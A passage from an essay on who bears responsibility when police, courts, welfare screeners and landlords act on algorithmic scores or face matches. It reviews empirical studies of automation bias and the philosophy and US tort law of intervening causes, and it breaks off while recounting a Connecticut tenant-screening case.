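Many US courts give judges a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit another crime. Most of these scores come from simple statistical formulas. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), for example, uses nine facts about a person's age and criminal history.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin. At each bail hearing, a judge chose between releasing the person on a signature and demanding cash. The researchers calculated the PSA's recommendation in all 1,891 cases but showed it to the judge in only about half, selected at random. Judges who had not seen the recommendation still made the same choice in about 70% of cases. Among those who had seen it, agreement was 5.6 percentage points higher, or about three cases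 in four. Most of that agreement would have happened without the tool, so the agreement rate alone does not show how far judges were deferring to it.

The trial found no improvement in how well the judges identified who would miss court or reoffend. The PSA's recommendations were harsher than the judges' decisions, and following them automatically would have imposed cash bail on more people who did not need it.

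Virginia's scores had more influence on sentences. In the early 2000s the state began using them to recommend alternatives to jail and prison for low-risk, nonviolent offenders. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared offenders just below the cut-off for that recommendation with almost identical offenders just above it. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Even so, fewer than half of the people recommended for an alternative received one. Judges were often lenient with young offenders, whose age raised their scores, and they appeared to use the scores less over time. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found no detectable gain in public safety and no detectable reduction in incarceration.

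Overriding an algorithm shows that a judge exercised independent judgment, but not that the judgment was good. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) studied bail judges who departed from an algorithm's recommendations. When they did, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. According to the working paper, the remaining 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of whether someone will reoffend or miss court.

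Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed this research and concluded that the tools have had modest effects at most on bail and sentencing. They found no sign that judges treat the scores as a substitute for thinking. But judges are unusual among recipients of AI outputs because they have long experience and secure authority, and they hear from lawyers on both sides. A letting agent with forty applications to clear by evening has none of these advantages.

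### Child-welfare screeners and a faulty score

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers see what trained staff do with wrong scores. The county runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect, and call screeners decide which reports to investigate. In August 2016 it began giving them a score from 1 to 20, based on the chance that the child would later enter care or be the subject of another report. A high enough risk produced a "mandatory" flag, and the screener then needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. The fault fed incorrect data into some scores, often by recording a family's history as zero.

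In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores for 11,802 reports and compared them with the scores the screeners had seen. The tool clearly affected screeners' decisions. Among reports that deserved a mandatory flag, the share they investigated rose from 58% before the launch to 71% afterwards. But they investigated only 66% of the reports that carried the flag, and 57% of those that carried it by mistake. They also noticed risk that the tool had missed. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest.

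This is the best field evidence that people can catch a tool's errors, but it is less reassuring for families the tool wrongly rated as dangerous. Screeners were much better at correcting scores that were too low than scores that were too high, except in the highest band. More than half of the mistaken flags still ended in an investigation, although some of those reports would have justified one anyway. Most of the scoring errors were also small, so the study is weaker evidence of how screeners would handle a large one.

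De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest two reasons for the screeners' success. The screeners could open the records the software used to calculate the score, and they had learned to do the job without the software. Staff who start after a tool is introduced may never learn to work without it. The Fargo detectives lacked the first advantage because they were mistaken about which photograph West Fargo had searched.

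### Why people go along with an output

Early research on automation bias studied pilots in highly automated cockpits and operators of industrial equipment. It distinguished errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine gave no warning, from errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong output despite evidence against it. Hale's arrest was an error of commission. Later studies also found the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, in which people ignore useful advice after seeing the software make mistakes. Gaudeul and colleagues interpreted the behaviour of the professionals they studied as algorithm aversion.

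The kind of task may help explain the difference. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the early work mostly concerned diagnosis, where there is a right answer that a person could in principle find. Researchers have found aversion mainly in forecasting, where everyone expects some mistakes. A judge knows that nobody can be sure whether a defendant will reoffend. A face match looks more like a fact, because Hale either is the man in the picture or isn't. This could be partly why judges often depart from bail scores while some police have treated face matches as identifications. The comparison is only suggestive, because judges and police also differ in training and in the time they have.

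Earlier studies reviewed by De-Arteaga and colleagues found that people rely more on software when they are short of time or the task is complicated. Wilson's team set a four-minute limit to imitate the time pressure of real CV screening. An institution that buys a tool to save staff time may therefore leave them too little time to check its output.

Confirmation bias can make a wrong output more persuasive when it fits what people already believe, and the inspectorate found such bias at West Midlands Police. Gaudeul and colleagues concluded that professionals followed the discriminatory tool more often when it discriminated in line with their own preferences. But they also found that personal prejudices affected choices no more with a tool than without one, so their experiment gives only mixed support to the idea that software amplifies existing bias.

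Officials may also follow a recommendation because it protects them if things go wrong. Bail judges in Kentucky already had risk scores when, in June 2011, they also began to receive a recommendation not to require money bail from low- and moderate-risk defendants. The method of prediction stayed the same, so the effect of the recommendation could be measured separately. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that the recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in cases near the cut-off. She argues that judges take less of the blame for a crime committed by someone they released on a recommendation.

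The Kentucky result matters for suppliers because it means that turning a score into an instruction can change decisions without adding any information. An earlier draft of Albright (2024) used the result to answer a company whose healthcare algorithm had referred fewer Black patients than equally sick white patients for extra care. The company had said that its recommendation was "just one of many data elements" that doctors considered. Kentucky's judges also had many other facts to consider, and the recommendation still changed their decisions. However, the legislature had designed Kentucky's recommendation, so a software company was not responsible for that choice.

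Elections offer a second test of the same motive. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and the rate of misconduct by released defendants barely changed. The judges probably feared the headlines if they released someone the software had rated high-risk, since their confidence in the algorithm is unlikely to have changed with the election calendar. The same fear could affect a detective who has to explain why they ignored a match.

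### Does requiring a human check help?

Many governments respond to the risk of bad outputs by requiring a person to review them. Green examined 41 policy documents on government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machines, fourteen stressed the discretion of officials, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. Green argues that such policies are flawed because people are bad at telling right outputs from wrong ones, and neither training nor explanations reliably fix this. Green also argues that the policies make flawed tools seem acceptable, because an agency can answer every criticism by saying that an official makes the final decision. If the tool then causes harm, agency leaders and vendors can blame that official, who usually had no say in choosing or designing it.

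In *State v. Loomis* (2016), one of Green's examples, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS, a commercial risk score, in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that a score that never changes a decision is useless, and that if it does change decisions, the court should have asked whether it was good enough to influence them.

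Green also discusses Robert Williams's arrest in Detroit, after which all three companies behind the face recognition system blamed the police investigation. The police chief agreed, saying that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", but he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green concludes that the chief and the vendors were more responsible than the officers who carried out the arrest. The admission supports the criticism of the chief, who kept the system in use, but it also weakens the officers' excuse if they knew how often the system failed.

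Some of the field evidence contradicts Green's claim that people cannot provide useful oversight. The Allegheny screeners caught many errors, as Green acknowledges, and Dane County judges who saw the PSA's recommendations made fewer mistakes than the PSA would have made alone. But most of the bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied made outcomes worse by overriding the algorithm, and Michigan's benefits staff approved thousands of false fraud findings. These results suggest that a human check can work, but an institution has to test whether its own staff notice wrong outputs with the time and records they actually have, instead of assuming that they do.

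The second half of Green's argument still applies when the checking works. Good work by an agency's staff does not excuse its decision to buy a poor tool. That is a reason to scrutinise the agency and the vendor as well as the reviewer, but not to abolish review. Green thinks some improvement is possible and mentions prompting people to reach a preliminary decision before they see the output. If the detective had first listed what would rule a suspect in or out, Hale's alibi might have come up sooner.

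### What nobody has measured

These studies cannot show how often real institutions act on a wrong output without checking it. Researchers would need to know how many wrong outputs police forces, employers and lenders receive and what staff do with each one. Allegheny comes closest to providing this, but it is a single county that chose to disclose its fault and share its data, and agencies willing to do that are probably more careful than most. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review, but that figure doesn't measure whether the reviewers read the applications.

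For many decisions, no one can tell which outputs were wrong. A court never learns whether a defendant it jailed would have reoffended if free. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) describes a related difficulty with the Act's human oversight provisions. European discrimination law relies heavily on context and judicial intuition, so a recruiter and a developer can reasonably disagree about what counts as a fair shortlist. Without an agreed right answer, it is hard to prove that a tool unduly influenced the recruiter. Wrongful arrests are easier to assess because an alibi can prove that the match was wrong.

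The court studies are also limited to a few scoring tools, mostly simple and nearly all in the United States. They offer little evidence about how an official responds after asking a general-purpose assistant a question and getting a fluent, confident paragraph, as happened in the West Midlands. People might find such an answer more persuasive than a number from 1 to 20, or they might have learned to distrust it.

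Whether a particular detective relied on a match depends on which records they opened, whom they called, and what they would have done without it. Search logs and the case file are better evidence of that than any experiment, because average results cannot settle an individual claim.

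## Does a later free choice relieve the one who supplied the input?

Suppose the search logs and the case file prove that the detective would not have arrested Hale without the match. The vendor can still answer that nobody made the detective apply for a warrant. Few people blame a hardware shop for a burglary, even if the burglar could not have broken in without the crowbar it sold him. The burglar decided to break in, and that seems to settle who is to blame. Philosophers disagree about whether a later choice relieves the people who acted earlier of responsibility, and about how free and well informed the choice must be to do so.

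### Hart and Honoré's principle

Philosophers call this idea the voluntary-intervention principle. H. L. A. Hart and the legal scholar Tony Honoré gave it its best-known form in *Causation in the Law*, first published in 1959. Bazargan-Forward (2016) quotes their statement of it in *Accountability and Intervening Agency*. The "free, deliberate and informed intervention of a second person" normally relieves the first person of criminal responsibility if the second is not acting in concert with the first and intends the harm or recklessly courts it. Versions of the principle appear in civil law too.

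In one of Hart and Honoré's examples, a man throws a lit cigarette into bracken and starts a small fire. Just as the flames are dying, a stranger deliberately pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. The forest would have survived without the cigarette, but Hart and Honoré held that the stranger, not the smoker, caused the forest fire. If an ordinary breeze had revived the flames, the smoker would have caused the forest fire.

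Hart and Honoré's argument starts from what people want to know when they ask for a cause, as the legal philosopher John Gardner explains in *Causation in the Law*, an encyclopedia entry with the same title as their book. Someone explaining a fire looks for something abnormal, so they don't usually mention the oxygen in the room, which is nearly always there. Hart and Honoré thought that people trace an explanation back from the harm until they reach a new and independent cause, such as the stranger with the petrol. Gardner finds this easy to grasp but hard to justify. An account of the forest fire has to include the petrol, but it is not obvious why it should then leave out the cigarette.

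In *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, Summers uses experimental psychology to argue that Hart and Honoré were right about how people ordinarily pick out causes. That helps explain why the vendor's answer sounds natural, but it doesn't show that the answer is fair, since people could share a habit of blaming whoever acted last.

In *Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), the House of Lords used the principle to clear a drug supplier, holding that he had not caused the death of the adult who chose to inject the drug. Du Bois-Pedain (2021), in *Novus Actus and Beyond*, objects that an addict craving the next dose is a strange model of free choice. The case is also a poor guide to Hale's, because the drug user risked his own life, whereas Hale took no risk and made no choice.

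### Choices made under mistake, pressure or duty

Hart and Honoré did not think that every later decision relieves the earlier party. A nurse who injects poison, believing it to be medicine, acts freely but by mistake, so whoever swapped the contents of the syringe remains responsible. A cashier who hands over money at gunpoint knows what is happening but acts under pressure. Honoré wrote in an earlier version of the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry on causation in the law that someone who deceives or coerces another person would naturally be said to cause what that person does.

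The current *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry lists conditions, drawn from decided cases in English-speaking countries, under which a later person's choice relieves the earlier party. The later person must be a responsible adult who acts from their own motives, not one the earlier party supplied. They must not act under threats, natural necessity or legal duty. They must also be seriously at fault, usually by intending the harm and sometimes by being reckless about it, but not merely by being negligent.

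Staff in an institution often fail at least one of these conditions. The judge who signed Hale's warrant acted deliberately, but had a legal duty to rule on the application. Nor did the judge make an informed decision to jail someone based on a face match, because the judge did not know that the identification came from software.

Du Bois-Pedain doubts that the words "free, deliberate and informed" explain how courts decide. In one case, a gunman used a hostage as a shield, and a police officer firing at him killed the hostage. The courts held the gunman responsible for the death. Yet the officer's shot was voluntary and blameworthy enough to support a civil claim for negligence. If courts call the officer's act unfree in the criminal case and free in the civil one, they must be relying on something else, such as how predictable it was that police would shoot back.

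### Two detectives and a biased employer

The detective who accepted the match with Hale acted freely and deliberately, but the match was wrong, and the detective jailed an innocent man believing he was the thief. The detective did not make an informed choice to harm Hale, and neither intended the harm nor saw that it was likely. So the vendor cannot use Hart and Honoré's principle to escape responsibility.

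The vendor might reply that the detective knew the name came from a computer and knew that computers make mistakes. Whether that is enough depends on how much a person has to know for a choice to be informed. In *Field*, another English case that du Bois-Pedain discusses, a man who wanted his victim dead encouraged him to drink a large amount of whisky. The judge told the jury that the victim's decision to drink was informed only if he knew the other man meant the drink to kill him, and the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction. Du Bois-Pedain objects that the victim knew what whisky was and how strong it was, and that the other man's secret purpose did not change the drink. This objection does not help the vendor, because the detective lacked a fact about the match itself, knowing only that some matches are wrong and not that this one was.

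The principle matters only when an earlier party was at fault and wants to be relieved of responsibility because of what someone else did next. A vendor can lose this defence and still not be responsible, because it may have done nothing wrong.

Now suppose the result carried a warning that the picture was too dark for a reliable comparison, and the detective read it and applied for the warrant anyway. The detective still did not know that Hale was innocent, but knowingly ran a serious risk of jailing an innocent person. That is close to what Hart and Honoré meant by recklessly courting harm, so the vendor has a much better claim to be relieved of responsibility.

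A lot depends on how specific the warning is. A warning to verify the match that appears on every result gives the detective no reason to doubt this match more than any other. Ignoring such a warning is probably negligent, but negligence is not normally enough to relieve the vendor. A warning about this particular picture gives the detective the missing fact. The warning that Angela Lipps says a Fargo detective left out of the warrant application was general.

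An employer who buys a CV-ranking tool because it marks down older applicants understands the tool and wants the result. If the employer is also under no pressure, then on Hart and Honoré's view it caused the discrimination and the vendor did not, unless the two acted in concert, for example by adjusting the rankings together. A vendor that advertised the tool as a way to get a younger workforce would also find it harder to deny responsibility, because it would have supplied some of the employer's motive.

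Another employer might use the same tool without knowing that it was biased. The vendor sold both employers the same faulty product and took the same amount of care in testing it. Yet the principle relieves the vendor of responsibility only where the employer wanted to discriminate. Some philosophers would accept this result, because the knowing employer took control of what happened. Others see it as a sign that the principle makes the vendor's responsibility depend on the wrong person.

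### Feinberg on causing voluntary actions

The principle rests on the idea that an act is either a person's own or the work of whoever made them do it. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg rejected this either/or view in "Causing Voluntary Actions", which he presented at a colloquium in 1964. He saw nothing mysterious in one person causing another to act voluntarily, since people provoke, persuade and tempt one another all the time.

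Feinberg compared prompting another person's act to pulling a trigger. If a slight and ordinary stimulus is enough to set someone off, most of the explanation lies in that person's own character. But if only a powerful stimulus could have moved them, the act belongs partly to whoever supplied it, even though the person who acted still made a choice. Feinberg asked how "expectable" the later act was, not only whether it was voluntary. The more expectable the act, the less likely it is to break the causal connection. Du Bois-Pedain counts as expectable both what people tend to do, judging from experience, and unusual reactions that the first party had special reason to expect.

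Du Bois-Pedain tests Feinberg's idea on *Wallace*, in which a woman threw acid over a former lover while he slept. He was left in constant pain, and after doctors ruled out any improvement, he was lawfully euthanised in Belgium at his own request. His request was deliberate and informed, and the doctors acted independently of his attacker, so Hart and Honoré's formula seems to relieve her of responsibility for his death. On Feinberg's approach she remains responsible, because it took the ruin of his life to make him want to die. The Court of Appeal allowed the murder charge to go to a jury, which convicted her only of causing grievous bodily harm with intent.

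Feinberg's approach could change the result for the detective who ignored the warning. If the vendor's records showed that officers regularly made arrests despite such warnings, the vendor could have expected this arrest, and the detective's recklessness would not fully relieve the vendor of responsibility. Some of the experiments with bad recommendations suggest the same conclusion.

The employer who wanted to exclude older applicants needed very little prompting, so the employer's own wishes explain most of what happened. But du Bois-Pedain adds that someone who knowingly exploits another person's weakness cannot escape responsibility on the ground that the person was easy to persuade. A vendor that sought out employers with a reputation for age discrimination could not use their eagerness to buy as a defense.

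Feinberg's test draws no clear line, because expectability comes in degrees and he did not define it closely. The test is also harder to apply to a supplier with many customers. A company with 10,000 customers can be nearly certain that some of them will misuse its product, however well it chooses and instructs them. If that made every misuse expectable, a large supplier could never be relieved of responsibility. It is fairer to ask what the company had reason to expect from this kind of customer, using the tool for this kind of task, with the information the company had given them.

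### Does a later wrongdoer make an earlier one less responsible?

Michael Zimmerman's "Intervening Agents and Moral Responsibility" (1985) goes further than Feinberg, concluding that intervening people make no special difference to how responsible someone else is. Zimmerman suggested that they seem to matter because their actions are often hard to foresee and control. That reason does not apply when the actions are easy to foresee.

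Bazargan-Forward gives two examples. In one, a construction worker carelessly leaves the keys in a bulldozer overnight, and a vandal takes it for a joyride and damages property. In the other, the worker forgets to lock the parking brake before a gale, and the wind pushes the bulldozer into the property. If joyriders were as common in the area as gales, it is hard to see why the worker should be less responsible for leaving the keys than for forgetting the brake. Bazargan-Forward agrees that the vandal's involvement does not in itself make the worker's carelessness any less bad.

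Zimmerman's argument suggests comparing the detective with a system that automatically issues warrants from the vendor's matches, much as Michigan's software issued findings of fraud. A careless vendor could hardly deny responsibility for the warrants that system issued. Replacing the system with a detective who approves every match changes very little. A detective who catches nine errors in ten does change something, because the vendor then has good reason to expect that most of its errors will be caught.

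Bazargan-Forward considers how a later choice affects risk. Suppose a wrong match leads to an arrest one time in ten, and the arrest leads to jail one time in two. The match then carries a one-in-twenty risk of jail, while the arrest carries a one-in-two risk. This is a simple reason to judge the person who acts last more harshly. But Bazargan-Forward points out that the earlier party sometimes creates the greater risk, and the vendor of a widely used tool can easily do so. If the tool returned 1,000 wrong matches a year, the vendor should expect about 50 people to go to jail, whereas the detective in Hale's case endangered one person.

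There may be another reason to judge the later party more harshly. Bazargan-Forward argues that someone who exploits another's carelessness wrongs both the victim and the careless person, by making the careless person answerable for the harm. This fits an employer who uses a tool to discriminate after promising the vendor not to, but it fits the deceived detective badly, because the detective and the vendor both wanted to catch the thief. Some suppliers also have no standing to complain. In another of Bazargan-Forward's examples, a man throws his unwanted guns out of a car in a high-crime area, and someone uses one to commit murder. The man can hardly complain that the murderer has made him answerable for the death.

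The philosopher Hywel Lewis wrote in 1948 that nobody can be morally responsible for another person's conduct. Blomberg replies that Lewis seems to have rejected responsibility for outcomes altogether, because outcomes depend partly on luck. A vendor that relied on Lewis would therefore also excuse the detective from responsibility for Hale's nine days in jail, and the detective would be responsible only for deciding to seek a warrant.

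Blomberg imagines a gangster who wants a man dead. He truthfully tells a vengeful acquaintance that the man murdered someone the acquaintance loved, and the acquaintance freely takes revenge. Many people would hold the gangster responsible if he had lied. Blomberg argues that he is just as blameworthy for telling the truth, because he intended the killing and could foresee it equally well either way. Blomberg thinks a person who brings about someone else's wrongdoing recklessly or negligently, rather than intentionally, can still plausibly share the blame for it, but less than fully. That seems about right for a vendor that was careless about how often its tool identified the wrong man.

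### Helping without sharing the aim

For Hart and Honoré's supporters, the knowing employer's free choice means that the vendor did not cause the discrimination. They then need another way to explain how a vendor that knew what the employer was doing, and kept renewing the licence, could be responsible. They usually appeal to complicity, arguing that a person can be responsible for helping with a wrong that, on their theory, only someone else caused.

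Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, argues instead that accomplices are also causes. The main wrongdoer contributes directly, and the accomplice contributes through what the wrongdoer does. Gardner's encyclopedia entry considers someone who sells a killer a gun when the killer could have got one elsewhere. The sale may seem to have made no difference, but the killer used this gun, and a detailed enough description of the killing includes that fact. By the same reasoning, a vendor cannot escape responsibility by arguing that the employer would have bought a rival's biased tool, because the employer used this vendor's rankings to reject these applicants.

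Kutz (2007) argues in *Causeless complicity* that an accomplice need not have contributed causally. People often give help or encouragement that turns out to be unnecessary, so it is enough that the help could have contributed. On this view, a vendor might be complicit even if the employer would have rejected every older applicant without looking at the rankings. But Kutz's earlier book, *Complicity* (2000), links accountability to intentionally taking part in what others do, and an ordinary sale may not qualify.

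In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin argue that someone can be complicit in a wrong without sharing the wrongdoer's purpose. An aid worker who knows that the supplies also sustain an armed group can be complicit in what the fighters do, even while hating it. How much blame the worker deserves depends on how bad the wrong is, how much the contribution matters, what the worker knew, and whether the worker shared the fighters' purpose, which would make the complicity worse. The vendor that renews the licence for the fee could be complicit in the same way, without the aid worker's excuse that the supplies also save lives.

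Complicity describes Hale's case poorly, because the vendor did not help a detective it knew was doing wrong. If the vendor was careless, it harmed Hale by misleading a detective who was trying to do the job properly. Hale's complaint is about the vendor's own conduct and does not depend on treating the vendor as an accomplice.

### Harm the supplier foresees but does not want

A vendor may know that its tool will sometimes lead police to the wrong person but not want that to happen. Many philosophers think such harm is easier to justify than intended harm. The traditional version of this view, the doctrine of double effect, is often illustrated with two bomber pilots. One bombs a weapons factory and foresees that people living nearby will die. The other bombs the people to terrorise their country. According to the doctrine, only the first pilot could be justified, and only if destroying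 the factory is important enough to outweigh the deaths.

Du Bois-Pedain argues that intention matters to responsibility for outcomes because people who intend a harm have every reason to stop, even if it comes about in a way they never imagined. If they could not have foreseen the harm, they had no reason to avoid the act that led to it. A vendor that foresees some wrongful arrests falls between these two cases. It has a reason to change the tool or not sell it, but the benefits of solving crimes might outweigh that reason.

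T. M. Scanlon and other critics of double effect argue that intentions mainly matter to how we judge a person, and that whether an act is permissible depends on the reasons for and against it. Hale would have lost the same nine days whatever the vendor intended. Even defenders of the doctrine do not excuse all foreseen harm. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Michael Walzer argued that soldiers must try to reduce the civilian deaths they foresee but do not intend, and must accept some sacrifice to do so. By that standard, the vendor should stop its tool from returning names for very dark pictures, even if that makes it less impressive in a sales demonstration.

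The doctrine of double effect does little to excuse the vendor that knowingly serves the employer that discriminates. The vendor may not want older applicants to lose out, but the only benefit it can weigh against that harm is its licence income.

### The case for leaving responsibility with the institution

The best defence of the supplier begins with respect for other people's judgement and does not depend on a theory of causation. In *Kennedy (No 2)*, in a passage that du Bois-Pedain quotes, Lord Bingham described informed adults as "autonomous beings able to make their own decisions how they will act". Detectives are trained adults with the legal power to investigate. A company that considered itself really responsible for their arrests, as if they had made no decisions of their own, would be condescending to them and exaggerating its own importance.

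Dividing moral responsibilities between organisations also makes practical sense. The police can interview witnesses, inspect time records and ask a suspect where he was. The vendor usually sees only a picture and a list of similar faces. To judge whether each arrest was sound, it would need access to confidential case files, and a private company would then have a say in whom the police may arrest. Most people would not want that even if the company made fewer mistakes.

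The supplier can also argue that it could not offer anything useful if it had to answer for everyone's choices. Mapmakers, telephone companies and publishers of chemistry textbooks all make some crimes easier. If they had to answer for each of those crimes, many would withdraw products that do far more good than harm. A face-search company might stop serving police, including detectives who would have used its tool to clear an innocent suspect. Anthropic took a related view in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, where it asks Claude to be stricter about harm it would do directly than about harm that would come about through a third party's free actions. That guidance for the model's behaviour does not settle what Anthropic itself owes to someone harmed in this way.

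These are strong reasons not to make the vendor answer for the detective's whole investigation, but weaker reasons to excuse the vendor's own mistakes. Respecting the detective's judgement includes supplying the facts a sensible judgement requires, such as how often the tool fails on dark pictures. The division of work also depends on each side doing its share. The detective can check Hale's time records but cannot test the model on a million faces, and has to trust the vendor to have done so.

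Gardner's encyclopedia entry suggests a limit on the worry about cost. People seem to bear more risk for what they give others a reason to do than for what they merely give them an opportunity to do. A map only gives a burglar an opportunity, but a result with Hale's name at the top gives a detective a reason to arrest Hale, and police buy the tool to get such reasons. By the same test, a vendor that sells rankings to employers cannot compare itself to a telephone company, because the rankings give employers reasons to act and a telephone line gives callers only an opportunity.

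Blomberg allows that a rule relieving earlier parties of responsibility may be good legal policy even though it is wrong as an account of moral blame. Courts judge after the event and often cannot tell what the first party foresaw. This difficulty is greater when the first party is a person who spoke privately with another than when it is a company with test results, sales emails and customer complaints on file.

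The worry about cost is strongest for the developer of a general-purpose assistant. If the developer had no reason to expect a detective to ask the assistant to choose between four suspects, it has a good defense when the person arrested blames it. Its defense is much weaker if its staff had already read complaints about police using the assistant that way and left the assistant unchanged.

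## When does the law say the institution's decision broke the chain?

A court hearing Hale's claim against the face-search vendor would have to decide whether the detective's choice was a superseding cause, meaning a later event or decision that ends an earlier party's liability. In ordinary negligence cases, many US courts ask whether the harm was among the risks that made the earlier party's conduct careless. In cases under certain federal statutes, they ask whether the harm followed directly from the defendant's conduct. A careless supplier that could foresee the harm will often lose under the negligence test but win under the statutory one, so the result can depend on which law the injured person sues under.

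### The scope-of-risk test

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, publishes "Restatements" of US law, which judges often follow but don't have to. Under section 29 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence, a careless party is liable only for harm that results from the risks that made its conduct careless. Garmisa (2021), in *Court splits on rescue doctrine*, notes that this wording replaces the familiar phrase "proximate causation", which the drafters thought described the limit poorly.

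Suppose the vendor knew that dark pictures often produced wrong names and returned a top result for them anyway. That was careless because police might arrest the wrong person. They did, so Hale's nine days in jail fall within the risk that made the vendor careless. If the detective had instead slipped on a printout of the result and broken a wrist, the wrong name would still have been a but-for cause of the injury. But the vendor would not be liable, because the risk of someone slipping on a printout is not why returning the result was careless.

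Section 34 applies the same rule when someone else's independent act also helped cause the harm. Goldberg and Zipursky (2009), in *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort*, give the example of a train engineer who fails to sound the horn at a crossing. A careless driver bumps another car onto the track, and the train hits it. Under an older approach, the engineer escaped liability because the driver's carelessness came later, but section 34 allows the engineer and the driver to both be liable, with a jury dividing the damages between them.

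In another version, a manufacturing defect stalls a car on the track, and the train's engineer runs it down, intending to kill. The manufacturer is not liable, but only because nobody could have expected this. The result would be the same if a sinkhole had swallowed the car. Hart and Honoré would have relieved the manufacturer of liability because the engineer chose to kill. Under section 34, that choice matters only as evidence of how unlikely the event was.

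The change from earlier law is smaller than it looks. According to Open Casebook, a collection of law school teaching materials, the previous Restatement kept the term "superseding cause" but did not apply it to later negligence or crime that was a foreseeable result of the defendant's carelessness. State courts differ in the details. In a case about an injured rescuer, the Colorado Supreme Court (2024) recounted a lower court's ruling that even a crime does not break the chain if it was foreseeable and the harm was within the risk. Connecticut's courts no longer treat a negligent later act as a superseding cause. The Connecticut Supreme Court (2019) kept the doctrine for unforeseeable crimes and intentional wrongs, and held that it also covers criminal recklessness. In Connecticut, a detective who carelessly accepted a match would not end a careless vendor's liability, but an officer who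 framed Hale might.

Goldberg and Zipursky object that the Restatement misdescribes the law. Courts generally hold that nobody has a duty to stop one stranger from harming another, with limited exceptions. In their view, the Restatement's drafters turned those exceptions into a general rule that anyone who carelessly raises the risk of another person's wrongdoing can be liable for it. Under that rule, someone who co-signs a car loan for a friend prone to road rage could be liable to the people the friend hits. Courts have refused to go that far. An Illinois court rejected a claim against a loan co-signer, and in 1999 a federal appeals court dismissed a suit against a fertiliser manufacturer over a terrorist bombing.

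This is a serious objection to the Restatement as a summary of decided cases. It has less force in the face-search vendor's case than in the co-signer's, because police buy face search to find people to investigate and arrest, whereas a loan has nothing to do with road rage. The detective also used the tool for the job the vendor sold it to do, unlike the fertiliser manufacturer's customer, who misused the product.

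The choice of test also affects whether a judge or a jury decides if the chain was broken. Goldberg and Zipursky report that the drafters wanted to stop judges from throwing out claims that juries should hear. If a judge rules early on that the detective broke the chain, Hale may never see the vendor's test results or sales emails, which the vendor would usually have to hand over before a jury trial.

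Under tests based on foreseeability, a developer that never examines how its system fails can say it did not foresee the harm. Rane argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that people cannot be expected to predict harmful AI behaviour by instinct, so whether it is foreseeable depends largely on how diligently the system's creators look for it. At present they have little incentive to look. Negligence law partly deals with this problem by asking what a reasonable company would have found out, regardless of what the developer actually knew.

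Rane also discusses a lawsuit over a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in which Tesla argued that the driver should have been watching the road and stepped in. Rane writes that the jury found this unconvincing, but that is only partly right. The jury put about two-thirds of the fault on the driver and the rest on Tesla. The driver's bad conduct did not end Tesla's liability, which is how section 34 is supposed to work.

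### The first-step rule

The stricter approach grew out of cases about federal statutes. In *Holmes v. Securities Investor Protection Corp.* (1992), a racketeering case, the US Supreme Court required a "direct relation" between the defendant's conduct and the injury. In *Hemi Group v. City of New York* (2010), the city claimed that an online cigarette seller had cost it tax revenue by failing to report its sales. The Court rejected the claim because the loss came from customers who decided not to pay the tax, and it declined to extend liability "beyond the first step".

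In *Bank of America v. City of Miami* (2017), the US Supreme Court applied this reasoning to the Fair Housing Act, the main US law against housing discrimination. Miami alleged that banks had given Black and Latino borrowers worse mortgages, which led to foreclosures, lower property values and less tax revenue for the city. The Court held that foreseeability alone was not enough for liability under the Act. It reasoned that housing is so closely connected to the rest of economic life that one act of discrimination can cause harm far beyond the people directly involved, and that Congress had not promised a remedy for all of that harm. The Court left lower courts to decide where liability should end.

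The rule suits a case like Miami's, in which a city loses money because homeowners have lost their homes. Without some limit, shopkeepers and schools on the same streets could sue as well. The rule fits Hale's case less well. His injury did not result from an injury to someone else, so only the detective's decision could put him beyond the first step. *Hemi* gives some support for counting decisions as steps, since the customers' choices came between the seller and the city's loss. But a court that counts this way must also decide which decisions are separate steps, and almost any event can be divided into more steps.

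### A tenant-screening report in Connecticut

The most important case applying the first-step rule to a supplier concerns Mikhail Arroyo, who suffered a severe brain injury in an accident in 2015. In April 2016 his mother, Carmen Arroyo, asked to move to a larger flat in her building in Windham, Connecticut, so that he could live with her. WinnResidential, which managed the building, screened him with CrimSAFE, a product that CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions sold to landlords. It searched criminal records from more than 800 jurisdictions and reported any that met the landlord's criteria. CrimSAFE applied rules and did not predict how a tenant would behave, but landlords received its results much as they receive an AI score.

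The leasing agent saw only the words "Record(s) Found" and had no access to the record itself. She told Arroyo that the application had failed. Arroyo did not learn until December that the record was a Pennsylvania shoplifting charge from before the accident that was still pending. She got the charge withdrawn, and in June 2017, fourteen months after she had applied, WinnResidential let Mikhail move in. When she complained to a state commission, WinnResidential answered that it did not know the facts behind such findings because it trusted CoreLogic's reports. CoreLogic maintained that the landlord made the decisions.

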